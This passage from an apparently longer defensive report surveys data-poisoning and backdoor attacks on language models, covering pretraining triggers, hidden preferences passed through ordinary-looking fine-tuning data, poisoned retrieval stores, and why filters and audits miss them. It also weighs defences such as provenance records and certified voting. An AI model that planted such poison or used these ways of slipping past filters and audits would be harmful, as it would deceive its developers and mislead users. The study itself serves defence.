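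A more likely explanation is that only one of the behaviours has a trigger. A preference between two companies can affect any answer about them, and training on many clean conversations changes how the model answers questions in general. If the clean examples rarely or never contain a backdoor's trigger, little in the training will correct the model's response to it. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about one special situation.

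The way the attacker writes the poison matters too. Graf and colleagues used 40 questions and answers for each pair of companies and repeated them to reach the desired share. Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, all presenting the planted rule as a fact. When they used imitation conversations instead, the rate for the largest model fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. No one has yet trained models on both kinds of poison in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the trigger and how much from the writing.

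The agent backdoor also took far more poison than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1 per cent is roughly 500,000 documents, and at the 4 per cent survival rate for comments, an attacker would have to publish more than 12 million comments to get that many into the data. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 1.4 per cent of requests over 32 attempts. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues recorded no successes after fine-tuning in any of five runs. They trained only one model for each of these settings, so the small numbers are uncertain, but the results show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

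### How much of the poison a filter has to catch

If 100 poisoned documents are too few to install the gibberish backdoor, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a filter that receives N of them has to remove at least a share of 1 − 100/N. That is 60 per cent of 250 documents, 90 per cent of 1,000 and 99 per cent of 10,000. This requirement is slightly stricter than necessary, since the real threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

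If a filter removes a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 of them in the training set has to get 250/(1 − r) as far as the filter. A filter that catches 99 per cent raises the requirement from 250 to 25,000. That is a real obstacle for someone writing comments by hand, but a much smaller one for someone who posts them with a program. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall, meaning they would have to catch almost every poisoned document.

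A filter that catches more poison usually also flags more harmless text. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of a billion clean documents, the developer loses 10 million of them. Suppose it also catches 150 of 250 poisoned documents, just enough to reduce the number left to 100. Then only about one in 67,000 flagged documents is poisoned. At a minute per document, checking them all would take one person about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work.

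In practice a developer would delete the flagged documents without reading them. Losing 1 per cent of the text may not matter much, but the developer would not find out whether the filter had caught any poison. A developer could test the filter by planting known examples in a copy of the data and counting how many get through, much as Graf and colleagues did. This test measures only how well the filter catches the kinds of poison the developer thought to plant, and an attacker may write something different.

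### Filtering works better when the topic is known

A developer who knows what to remove is in a much better position. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected as examples of the topic. They then removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, 8.42 per cent of the total.

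They deliberately removed too much, to miss as little as possible. For the last part of training, which used more specialised text, they also tried a less strict filter. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents checked everything the word list had flagged, and documents it classified as harmless were returned to the dataset. This cut removals at that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

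The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse on questions about the unwanted topic and showed no measurable loss elsewhere. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, on up to 300 million tokens of text about the topic. They could still use the information if someone included it in a prompt, so filtering does not protect an application that retrieves harmful documents.

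O'Brien and colleagues had examples to build their filter from and a benchmark to test it. They could also accept losing harmless documents on the topic along with the dangerous ones. A developer looking for unknown poison usually has neither the examples nor the benchmark. Even if the developer guesses the subject, a topic filter cannot distinguish a false comment about vaccines from a true one, and deleting both would leave the model with less information about vaccines. A word list is also of little use against a backdoor planted through documents that read like ordinary technical notes. Fine-tuning presents the same problem, although its datasets are small enough for people to read.

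Defending against an attack gets easier once someone has discovered it. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. With examples from a known campaign, the developer can run the kind of search O'Brien and colleagues carried out. But models trained on the poisoned text may already be in use by then.

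Until then, developers can filter text by its source, without guessing what the poison looks like. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them more strictly than the article above. Developers could also give less weight to pages that anyone can write on, or compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag newly added comments. Removing comments takes little from a newspaper article, but on a help forum it would remove the main content. Website owners could reduce the problem by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. WordPress, a program for running websites, is used on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so safer default settings in WordPress would reach most of them.

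Customers of a closed provider can't filter its pretraining data, but if they run agents, they can limit what a backdoor can do. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls don't depend on knowing the trigger, because the malicious command has to pass through them before it runs. They don't help with a chatbot that has learned to favour one company, because its biased recommendation is text, with no command to block.

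## Cleaning a fine-tuning set when the poisoned examples look ordinary

A team can check every example in a small fine-tuning dataset, but this helps only if the poisoned examples differ visibly from the rest. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned examples that looked ordinary. The answers came from a model with a strong preference, for example for the United Kingdom, but did not openly refer to it. Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference, and none of the cleaning methods they tested consistently prevented this.

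### How the cleaning methods work

A word-frequency filter divides each word's frequency in the suspect dataset by its frequency in a reference dataset. If a word occurs 50 times per 100,000 words in the suspect data and 5 times per 100,000 in the reference, the ratio is 10. The filter removes every example that contains a word with a ratio above some threshold. This method suits backdoors with an unusual trigger phrase, because the attacker has to repeat the phrase across the poisoned examples.

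The second method uses a language model as a judge. In the version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the judge reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples, describes anything suspicious, and then checks each example in the dataset against that description. The third method keeps every example but has a language model paraphrase the answers, much like the rewriting of web pages before pretraining.

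The remaining methods look for outliers among the examples' embeddings. Activation clustering groups the embeddings and flags unusually small groups. An isolation forest repeatedly splits them at random and flags any example left alone after only a few splits. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, since a group of poisoned examples may cause that variation. SPECTRE refines this method by first estimating how the clean data varies, so that poisoned examples distort the measurement less.

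Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example xᵢ the score

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the example's list of numbers, R̄ is the average over all examples, and v is the direction (with length one) along which the examples spread most around that average. A high score means the example lies far from the average along v. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, taking out 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect, and trains the model again.

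Suppose four clean examples lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a poisoned one lies at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0). Subtracting it from each point gives (−1, 0), (−3, 0), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (8, 0). These points spread most along the horizontal axis, so v = (1, 0). The scores are 1, 9, 4, 4 and 64, and the poisoned example has the highest.

The method needs clean examples to compare with. If poisoning shifted every example equally, the average would shift with them, and subtracting it would leave the scores unchanged. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates poisoned from clean examples when the poisoned share ε is below one half and the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. With 5 per cent poison, this condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart, and with 2 per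 cent about 17σ. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof does not guarantee it.

The method worked well on the images Tran and colleagues designed it for. With 5,000 training images per label, 250 altered images were enough to make a model misclassify more than 90 per cent of test images containing the trigger. After the researchers removed the outliers and retrained, the error rate on such images was within one percentage point of a clean model's. They applied the method to representations from a network that had been trained on the poisoned data and had learned to respond strongly to the trigger. When they applied it directly to the images, the signal was too weak to detect.

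They also examined the images of each label separately, but the free-text answers in a chat dataset have no such labels. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that a single direction was not always enough to separate poisoned examples of program code, so its defence combined the ten strongest directions.

### Old and new attacks under the same filters

Draganov and colleagues paired new answers with the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. The new answers seemed meant to teach a model to be brief, which they also did. The attack's four targets were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. The researchers fine-tuned four main models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-2 with 13 billion. They then asked each model roughly 50 variants of a question about its favourite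 religion, leader, president or country. The attack success rate was the share of answers that named the target.

The basic defences were given no information about the attack. The informed versions, which the paper calls oracle defences, had help that no real team would have. The judge received a description of the attack and its target, and the word-frequency filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference.

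The researchers first checked that the filters worked on older attacks. On a dataset with an odd trigger phrase, the basic word filter and the basic judge both caught every poisoned example. On two datasets that change a model's behaviour through seemingly harmless facts, the informed judge also caught every example, while the informed word filter caught all the examples in one dataset and none in the other. The team also rebuilt two attacks that hide the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking replies. A judge told how the answers were encoded removed all 1,035 poisoned examples in each and none of the 1,035 clean ones. However, this test used GPT-5 instead of the smaller GPT-5.1-mini. The paper reports no comparable check for paraphrasing or the embedding methods.

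The table gives Phantom Transfer's average attack success rates across the four models and four targets, using answers written by Gemma-3. The figure for uncleaned data averages the paper's individual results.

| Treatment of the training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% of examples | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 53% |
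| Model as judge, basic | 53% |
| Model as judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 36% |

Models trained on clean answers named the target only 0.25 per cent of the time. Random removal is unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so the five-point rise in the second row is presumably chance variation between training runs. Given that much variation, neither the word filters nor the judges had a clear effect. Paraphrasing reduced the rate by about a third compared with random removal, although Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal. The rate was still more than 100 times as high as with clean data.

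The filters had little effect because they flagged few of the poisoned examples. The word filters flagged 4 to 5 per cent of the poisoned data, often because of code formatting. This was about the share they were set to flag in harmless data. The informed judge flagged between 1.4 and 5.8 per cent, depending on the target. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2 per cent of the poisoned data but 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset. GPT-5.1-mini had already screened the poisoned data for visible signs of the preference, so a different or stronger judge might have found more.

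The team tested the embedding methods only on GPT-4.1 Mini, for which the average rate over the four targets was 63 per cent without cleaning. Activation clustering lowered it to 50 per cent, the isolation forest to 57 and SPECTRE to 58, while spectral signatures left it at 63. An eleventh defence, a classifier trained on real examples of all four kinds of poison, reduced the rate to zero for Stalin but left it between 34 and 56 per cent for the other three targets.

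The paper counts 11 defences, including random removal, which served only as a control. Two others are informed versions of basic defences, which leaves eight different methods.

### A signal spread over the whole dataset

The likely explanation starts with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment, in which a model told to be obsessed with cats generated sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, sometimes became fond of cats. The training data never mentioned cats, so searching it for references to them would turn up nothing to remove.

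A dataset can carry information that its individual examples do not. Suppose a phrase appears in 50 per cent of ordinary answers and in 52 per cent of answers from a model with a hidden preference. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both, finding the phrase in one answer raises the chance that it came from the model with the preference from 50 to only 51 per cent (0.52/1.02). A filter that removed every answer with the phrase would discard almost as many clean answers as poisoned ones. But over 10,000 answers, the sampling error of the phrase's frequency is only 0.5 percentage points, so a two-point difference stands out. Training adjusts the model on all the examples and can accumulate many such small differences.

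The trained classifier's results are consistent with this. It sorted examples into five classes, clean and four kinds of poison, and was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Single examples therefore contained some information about their origin, but too little for reliable filtering. The classifier recognised the Stalin data best, and this was the only case in which it stopped the attack.

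Subliminal learning alone does not explain Phantom Transfer. In the earlier experiments, the preference hardly passed between different families of models, and researchers suspected that both models had to start from the same initial weights. Phantom Transfer, however, worked from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, so one model's slight choices of words and framing can affect another. This would help explain why paraphrasing, which preserves most of the meaning, did not stop the attack. It would also explain why open-ended requests, which leave more room for such choices, transferred the preference better than factual questions. The researchers have not identified the features responsible.

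In another experiment, they altered the writing model's internal activations so that its data expressed the preference openly. Training on this data had less effect, with success rates below 20 per cent in most settings, even though they counted closely related answers as successes. How visibly the training data expressed a bias was therefore a poor guide to how much of it a model would learn. They do not claim that openly biased data produced in other ways would have equally little effect.

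It is also unclear how much the attack depends on the fine-tuning method. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the earlier effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, so their results don't show whether the attack would work as well if a team adjusted all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes GPT-4.1.

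### What audits of the trained models found

A team that can't clean the data can still question the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models with a preference for Reagan. The first used a program called Petri, in which one language model questioned the audited model over several turns and another scored the conversation. The second started the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let the model continue. The third asked the model about its favourite thing, its loyalty and what it should or shouldn't mention. GPT-5 judged the results of the last two.

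Direct questions worked best. GPT-5 reported that something was wrong in every evaluation of the four poisoned models, compared with 30 per cent of evaluations of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. But it correctly identified a steered preference in at most 60 per cent of cases for any model, and in none for OLMo-2. Petri's scores barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. All four poisoned models were compared with the clean Gemma-3, so for the three that were not Gemma-3, some of the difference may come from the model itself rather than the poisoning.

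The researchers then built a backdoored version, in which a preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when the question mentioned a particular politician. Direct questions now raised an alarm in 20 per cent of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10 per cent for the clean model. Only Gemma-3 still stood out, at 80 per cent. No alarm identified a backdoor, and no explanation mentioned the politician or Catholicism.

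The audits did worse because their questions did not contain the trigger, so the backdoored models gave mostly ordinary answers. A later section on DeepSeek covers further options for auditors with access to a model's weights.

### How far the result reaches

In most experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so a filter could only choose which poisoned examples to keep. This matters most for the embedding methods, which look for a minority that differs from the rest. The team also used embeddings from a general-purpose text model, although Tran and colleagues had found that their method needs representations in which training has amplified the signal. The failure of the four embedding methods is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on a dataset that was 5 per cent poison, using representations from the model trained on it.

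The lack of a clean majority doesn't explain why the judge and the paraphraser failed, since both can work on each example without comparing it with others. They also failed on the backdoored dataset, in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. A wholly poisoned dataset could also occur in practice, because teams often download complete sets of answers written by a language model, and a single supplier then controls every answer in the set.

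An attacker who controls only part of a dataset has less influence. In a test using a preference without a trigger, Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered instead for backdoors planted in pretraining. This may be because clean examples weaken a general preference more than a backdoor whose trigger they rarely contain, but the studies also differ in the training stage, the kind of poison and the behaviour they measured.

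The planted trait, naming Britain as a favourite country, does little harm in itself. The researchers did not test whether the models also gave biased advice or misstated facts, nor did they test code quality or reinforcement learning. Other traits also transferred to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. After poisoned training, all its answers to questions on the subject contained claims of superior intelligence, compared with 10 per cent after clean training.

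The attack also did not work reliably for every target. In a test with 30 public figures, the share of answers naming the target rose by an average of 7 percentage points in the smallest version of Gemma-3, 9 in the middle one and 14 in the largest. Even in the largest, 19 of the 30 figures gained less than 10 points. The attack tended to work better for people the model was already positive about, such as Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela. Data written by GPT-4.1 hardly ever made a model favour Stalin, possibly because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the role.

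The researchers also did not formally test human reviewers. The examples looked harmless to the researchers themselves, but someone comparing large samples from two sources might notice a difference in tone that a filter or a person reading one example at a time would miss.

### Crowdsourced examples

Furukawa and Oprea found in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) that poison can still escape filters when it makes up a small part of a dataset. They studied companies that fine-tune a model on conversations contributed by users. Their attacker used poisoned contributions to make the trained model more likely to repeat other users' questions, rather than to plant a backdoor or an opinion. The repeated questions could expose private or commercially valuable data.

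The researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones, mostly about mathematics, and tried four filters. CVDD learns what normal text looks like and flags text that differs from it. DATE trains a network to recognise disturbed words and sentences, and SIK looks for isolated points among embeddings. The researchers applied these three to the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, and set them to flag 2 per cent of the examples. The fourth filter was a language model that judged the quality and safety of each pair.

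Five of the ten configurations caught no poison (the paper's text says "most"). CVDD applied to the answers did best overall, catching 39 per cent of the poisoned examples, though 63 per cent of the examples it flagged were harmless. DATE applied to the questions caught 40 per cent, but 98 per cent of its flags were false. The researchers had removed duplicates first, and these figures would be consistent with DATE finding two of only five distinct poisoned questions. The language model caught 4 per cent.

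If a filter catches 39 of 100 poisoned examples, 61 remain, and Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 could be enough to make a model leak more of other users' questions. In their strongest result, 50 poisoned examples raised from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent the share of these questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word. The effect was smaller for some other models. Training the model to predict the answers but not the questions reduced the leak, but in most cases the attacker kept some advantage.

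Filters that compare examples with one another can do much better when the poison repeats a pattern. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a small number of poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction to have any effect. Its filter, for datasets of images with text, checks whether similar-looking images also have similar texts, whether short phrases recur across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its image better. It ranks examples on each check and concentrates on those that stand out in several rankings.

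Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. In 13 of those configurations, the attack then succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Some attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked still got past it, and it removed good examples from datasets that contained no poison. It also relies on disagreements between images and text, which a dataset of written questions and answers does not have.

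### What a team can still do

A team can limit how many examples it accepts from any one contributor. If the limit is ten per verified person, an attacker who needs 50 has to pass the identity check five times. A limit does not help if the team buys the whole dataset from one company, so the team then needs to know who wrote the answers and with which model. If the team keeps a record of sources, as OWASP recommends, and a supplier later turns out to be untrustworthy, it can remove everything from that supplier without working out which examples are harmful.

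Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from, checks on the dataset as a whole, and audits of the trained model. They also note that adding clean data can weaken the attack if a team has enough data it trusts. A team that uses outside suppliers because it has too few examples of its own may not be able to do this.

Text generated by an unknown model needs particular caution because a reader cannot infer the model's preferences from its answers. The team can keep such data out of training until it knows where the data came from. It could also keep the instructions, discard the answers, and have a model it trusts write new ones. The clean datasets in the experiment were made in much this way, by having a model without the planted preference answer the same instructions, and models trained on them almost never named the target. Rewriting the answers would not be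 enough if the attacker had also poisoned the instructions, as in the backdoored version.

Finally, a team can train one model with a doubtful source and one without it, and compare them. Fine-tuning Gemma-3 or OLMo-2 on a single high-end graphics processor took Draganov and colleagues about an hour, so a team could test ten suppliers in about 11 hours, with one run on all the data and one run leaving out each supplier. Removing a source also changes the amount and style of the training data, so it is better to replace the source with trusted examples of the same kind. If two suppliers provide the same poison, removing only one may barely change the model.

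The paper's appendix suggests that such a comparison could reveal more than the planted preference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56 per cent after training on clean answers from Gemma-3, but averaged 29 per cent after training on the poisoned ones. For GPT-4.1 the scores were 70 and 57 per cent. A team with only the poisoned model might have assumed it scored lower because it was trained to give short answers. When GPT-4.1 wrote the data, the average gaps were below 10 points, so poisoning may be harder to detect this way if the attacker uses a better model.

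A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can make the same comparison, because it requires only the two models' answers, but it would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A team with open weights can also compare the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues consider this a promising way to find changes that the answers do not reveal.

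## Using a document store instead of fine-tuning

Instead of fine-tuning a model to answer questions about its products, a company can have the model answer from retrieved documents. Poisoned documents can still enter the document store, but they are easier to find and remove there.

### One tampered manual

Suppose a maker of heating boilers has 400 manuals and wants a model to answer its service engineers' questions. Somebody has altered one manual so that it says a safety valve should open at 6 bar instead of 3. The altered sentence reads as naturally as the original, so a filter that looks for odd wording would not flag it.

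If the company fine-tunes a model on the manuals, it first turns them into training examples, usually questions with answers. The false figure may end up in several examples, such as one about the valve and one about the yearly service. Training then adjusts the weights to make "6 bar" more probable after questions about this boiler. The error is now in two places, as text in the dataset and as small changes spread across weights that also hold what the model learned from the other 399 manuals.

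When an engineer asks about the valve, the fine-tuned model answers "6 bar" without consulting any document. If asked for a source, it can name a manual, perhaps even the right one, but it generates the title the same way it generates the rest of the answer. The company has no record connecting the answer to a page, so anyone who doubts the figure has to search the manuals and the training examples for it. Such a search is feasible for a specific number, but not for a preference like the one in the Phantom Transfer experiments, which no single example revealed.

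Correcting the manual doesn't change a model already trained on it. The company also has to correct every example made from the manual, train again from the original model and repeat its tests. Training the existing model a little further on new examples with the right figure is cheaper and would probably fix its answers to similar questions, but it might still answer "6 bar" when an engineer words the question differently.

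In the retrieval design, the company stores the manuals as passages, ideally each labeled with its manual's title, edition and page number. When the engineer asks about the valve, the program fetches perhaps ten passages, including the tampered one. The model answers "6 bar" and can cite the page. If the engineer opens that page, it will say 6 bar, so the citation makes the error look more trustworthy.

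If somebody doubts the figure, the citation leads them straight to the passage. If the application also logs which passages it fetched for each question, the company can find every engineer who may have received the false figure. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a tool called RAGForensics that automates part of the search for poisoned texts, identifying them step by step after someone has noticed an attack. Once the company replaces the passage, the next answer can draw on the corrected text.

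| | Fine-tuned on the manuals | Retrieves from the manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false figure ends up | In training examples and in the weights | In one or a few stored passages |
| How the company finds it | Tests the model, then searches the examples | Follows the citation or the log to the passage |
| How the company removes it | Corrects the examples and retrains from the original model | Replaces the passage and anything made from it |
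| What an answer can cite | Nothing the company can trace | Manual, edition and page |

Retrieval should also reduce the danger from signals spread thinly over a dataset, because the model receives only a few passages at a time and its weights do not change.

### What stays in the model

Because the weights do not change, any backdoor in the model when the company adopted it is still there. If an engineer's question contains the trigger, the model may behave as the attacker wants even if every manual in the store is correct. The trigger can also be in a retrieved passage, since a file path like the one Hu and colleagues used could easily appear in a technical manual. Deleting the passage would remove that occurrence of the trigger but leave the backdoor in place.

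The model that computes the embeddings is also trained, and most companies download it or rent it from a provider. If someone has poisoned its training data, the system may retrieve the wrong passages even from a clean store. A later section on a poisoned medical model discusses whether correct passages can override a false fact that the main model learned in training.

### Poison in the store

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) presented what they call the first attack of this kind on a retrieval system's documents. For each question they targeted, they added five texts to a store of 2,681,468. The system then gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

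The size of the store gave little protection because the planted texts competed only with passages relevant to the same question. If the program fetches ten passages, five planted ones can fill half of what the model reads, however many unrelated documents the store contains. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks like PoisonedRAG work only if the fetched passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

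The experiment closest to the boiler example suggests that an attacker does not always need such a majority. Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, built a question-answering system on official guidance to the UK's building regulations. The 150 test questions were about particular requirements, such as the width of an escape stair. With one planted passage per question, 11 to 16 per cent of the answers gave the attacker's value and omitted the correct one, although on average more than three of the four or five sources cited were genuine. Some of the genuine sources may not have contained the correct value, so the experiment only partly tests the majority rule.

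With five planted passages, the attack succeeded in at least two of three attempts on 33 of the 150 questions (22 per cent). The correct value was missing from about six in ten answers, so the attack often spoiled an answer without inserting the attacker's value. The wording of the answers gave little warning, because accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points while the share of answers that sounded strongly certain fell by only 4.3 points.

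Even the 22 per cent may understate the danger, because the scoring counted an attack as successful only if the answer omitted the correct value. In three further cases, He planted false notices saying that an amendment had changed a requirement. All 18 answers repeated the false value and described it as current. The scoring classed many of them as correct because they also gave the old value, but a builder who believed the answer would have used the false one.

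Other recent measurements vary widely. In tests by *Cordon-MAS* (2026), an undefended system endorsed the attacker's answer in 8 to 62 per cent of cases across five datasets, with an average of 27.5 per cent. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate was 38 per cent on Natural Questions and 52 per cent on a set of scientific claims. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that a 2025 benchmark of thirteen attacks and seven defences found retrieval systems of many designs broadly susceptible. A store of program code carries the same risk. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, lists a test in which poisoning such a store lowered the average security rate of model-written code from 60.8 to 50.6 per cent.

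These rates are lower than the 97 per cent from 2024, but the studies used different documents, numbers of planted texts and definitions of success, so the drop does not show that models have become harder to mislead. *Cordon-MAS* attributes GPT-4o's high rates to the model's better instruction-following, so a more capable model may be more vulnerable if nothing protects it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models could do better or worse.

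### Voting over training data

A defender can also accept that some poison will get through and limit how much it can change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for classifiers, models that choose from a fixed set of labels. The developer divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the k models vote on every input.

A hash of each example decides which part it goes into. The hash depends only on that example, so an attacker who adds a poisoned example cannot move any other example to a different part. Each added example therefore affects exactly one model. Levine and Feizi make the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control over that model's vote.

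Suppose 100 models vote on a picture, 71 for "cat" and 29 for "dog". Each vote the attacker switches takes one from "cat" and gives one to "dog", so the lead of 42 shrinks by two. After 20 poisoned examples the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and "cat" still wins. A twenty-first could produce a tie. In general, the prediction is safe against

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

changes to the training set. Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 71 votes against 29, the formula gives 20 if the runner-up wins ties and 21 if it doesn't.

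The formula counts examples that the attacker adds or removes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may go into another. The same vote therefore withstands only ten altered examples. The developer also has to make training repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, so that a model whose part is unchanged always votes the same way.

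This guarantee, or certificate, covers every possible kind of poison and needs no data known to be clean. It means the vote comes out as it would have without the poison, though that result may still be the wrong label. It applies to one input at a time, so a close vote on the next picture may have almost no protection.

The defence lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi tested their ensemble on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. With 50 models, the ensemble classified 70 per cent of test pictures correctly, and at least half of all test pictures kept their correct label after any nine changes to the training set. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 45 per cent. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn, and 1,200 models trained on about 50 images each still reached 96 per cent accuracy.

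Total training time does not have to rise. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model smaller to match its smaller share of the data. Sixteen of these models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. But every input had to pass through all sixteen, so the time to classify 50,000 test images rose from 14.8 to 119.4 seconds.

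For large language models, the bigger obstacle is that each model would get too little data. Even a unanimous vote of k models cannot withstand more than k/2 changes, so a guarantee against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment requires at least 500 models. Their largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting those among 500 models gives each one 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Even the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained, which is too small to be a useful assistant, was more than twice that size.

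Fine-tuning is more practical because all the models can start from the same pretrained one. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and trained a small set of added weights on each part for a model with 1 billion parameters. A vote among the resulting models chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool.

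One graphics processor took 150 seconds to run all 500 versions for an answer, while the original model took 0.3 seconds. Running them in parallel would reduce the time but require far more hardware. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning examples. If the shared pretrained model has a backdoor, all 500 versions may have inherited it and could vote for the attacker's answer.

### Voting over retrieved passages

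In a retrieval system, the same idea works without training any extra models. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that gives the model one retrieved passage at a time, collects an answer from each, and combines the answers. A planted passage can influence the answer based on it, but not the answers based on other passages.

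This is practical because one finished model produces all the answers. RobustRAG gives the model the same ten passages as an ordinary system would, but separately, so the total amount of retrieved text is unchanged. Repeating the question and instructions for each passage accounts for part of the extra work. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, answers took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as without the defence. Accuracy suffers less than in deep partition aggregation, because one relevant passage is often enough to answer a question, while a small part of a training set is rarely enough to train a good model.

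The possible answers to the question about the valve include 3 bar and 6 bar. The program fetches ten genuine passages, ranked by relevance. Seven support 3 bar. The third-ranked passage concerns a larger boiler and leads the model to answer 6 bar, and the fifth and ninth do not mention the valve. Passages that an attacker adds to the store can push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top ten. In the worst case, each planted passage also adds a vote for 6 bar.

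| Planted passages | Genuine votes left for 3 bar | Genuine votes left for 6 bar | Worst final vote | 3 bar guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 to 5 | No |

The lead among the remaining genuine passages must be larger than the number of planted ones. With three planted passages the lead is 4, which is enough, but with four it is only 3, which is not. If the attacker instead alters passages already in the store, as in the tampered manual, each alteration can take a vote from 3 bar and add one to 6 bar. The original 7 to 1 majority withstands two such alterations (5 to 3), but a third produces a tie (4 to 4).

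A company's manuals may state the valve pressure only once, which weakens this defence. Nine passages would then give no answer, and the tampered one's answer would win the vote. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence makes sense only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. That is a reasonable assumption for web searches, where many pages answer the same question. The boiler maker could add independent sources, such as design drawings and the parts database, because ten passages copied from the same tampered file would all give the same wrong answer.

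Voting is simple when the possible answers are fixed, but free-text answers have to be combined another way, since "3 bar" and "the valve opens at 3 bar" are the same answer in different words. One of RobustRAG's two methods extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. With the researchers' settings and eight usable answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two, so one planted passage cannot introduce a new word. With five or fewer usable answers, one appearance is enough.

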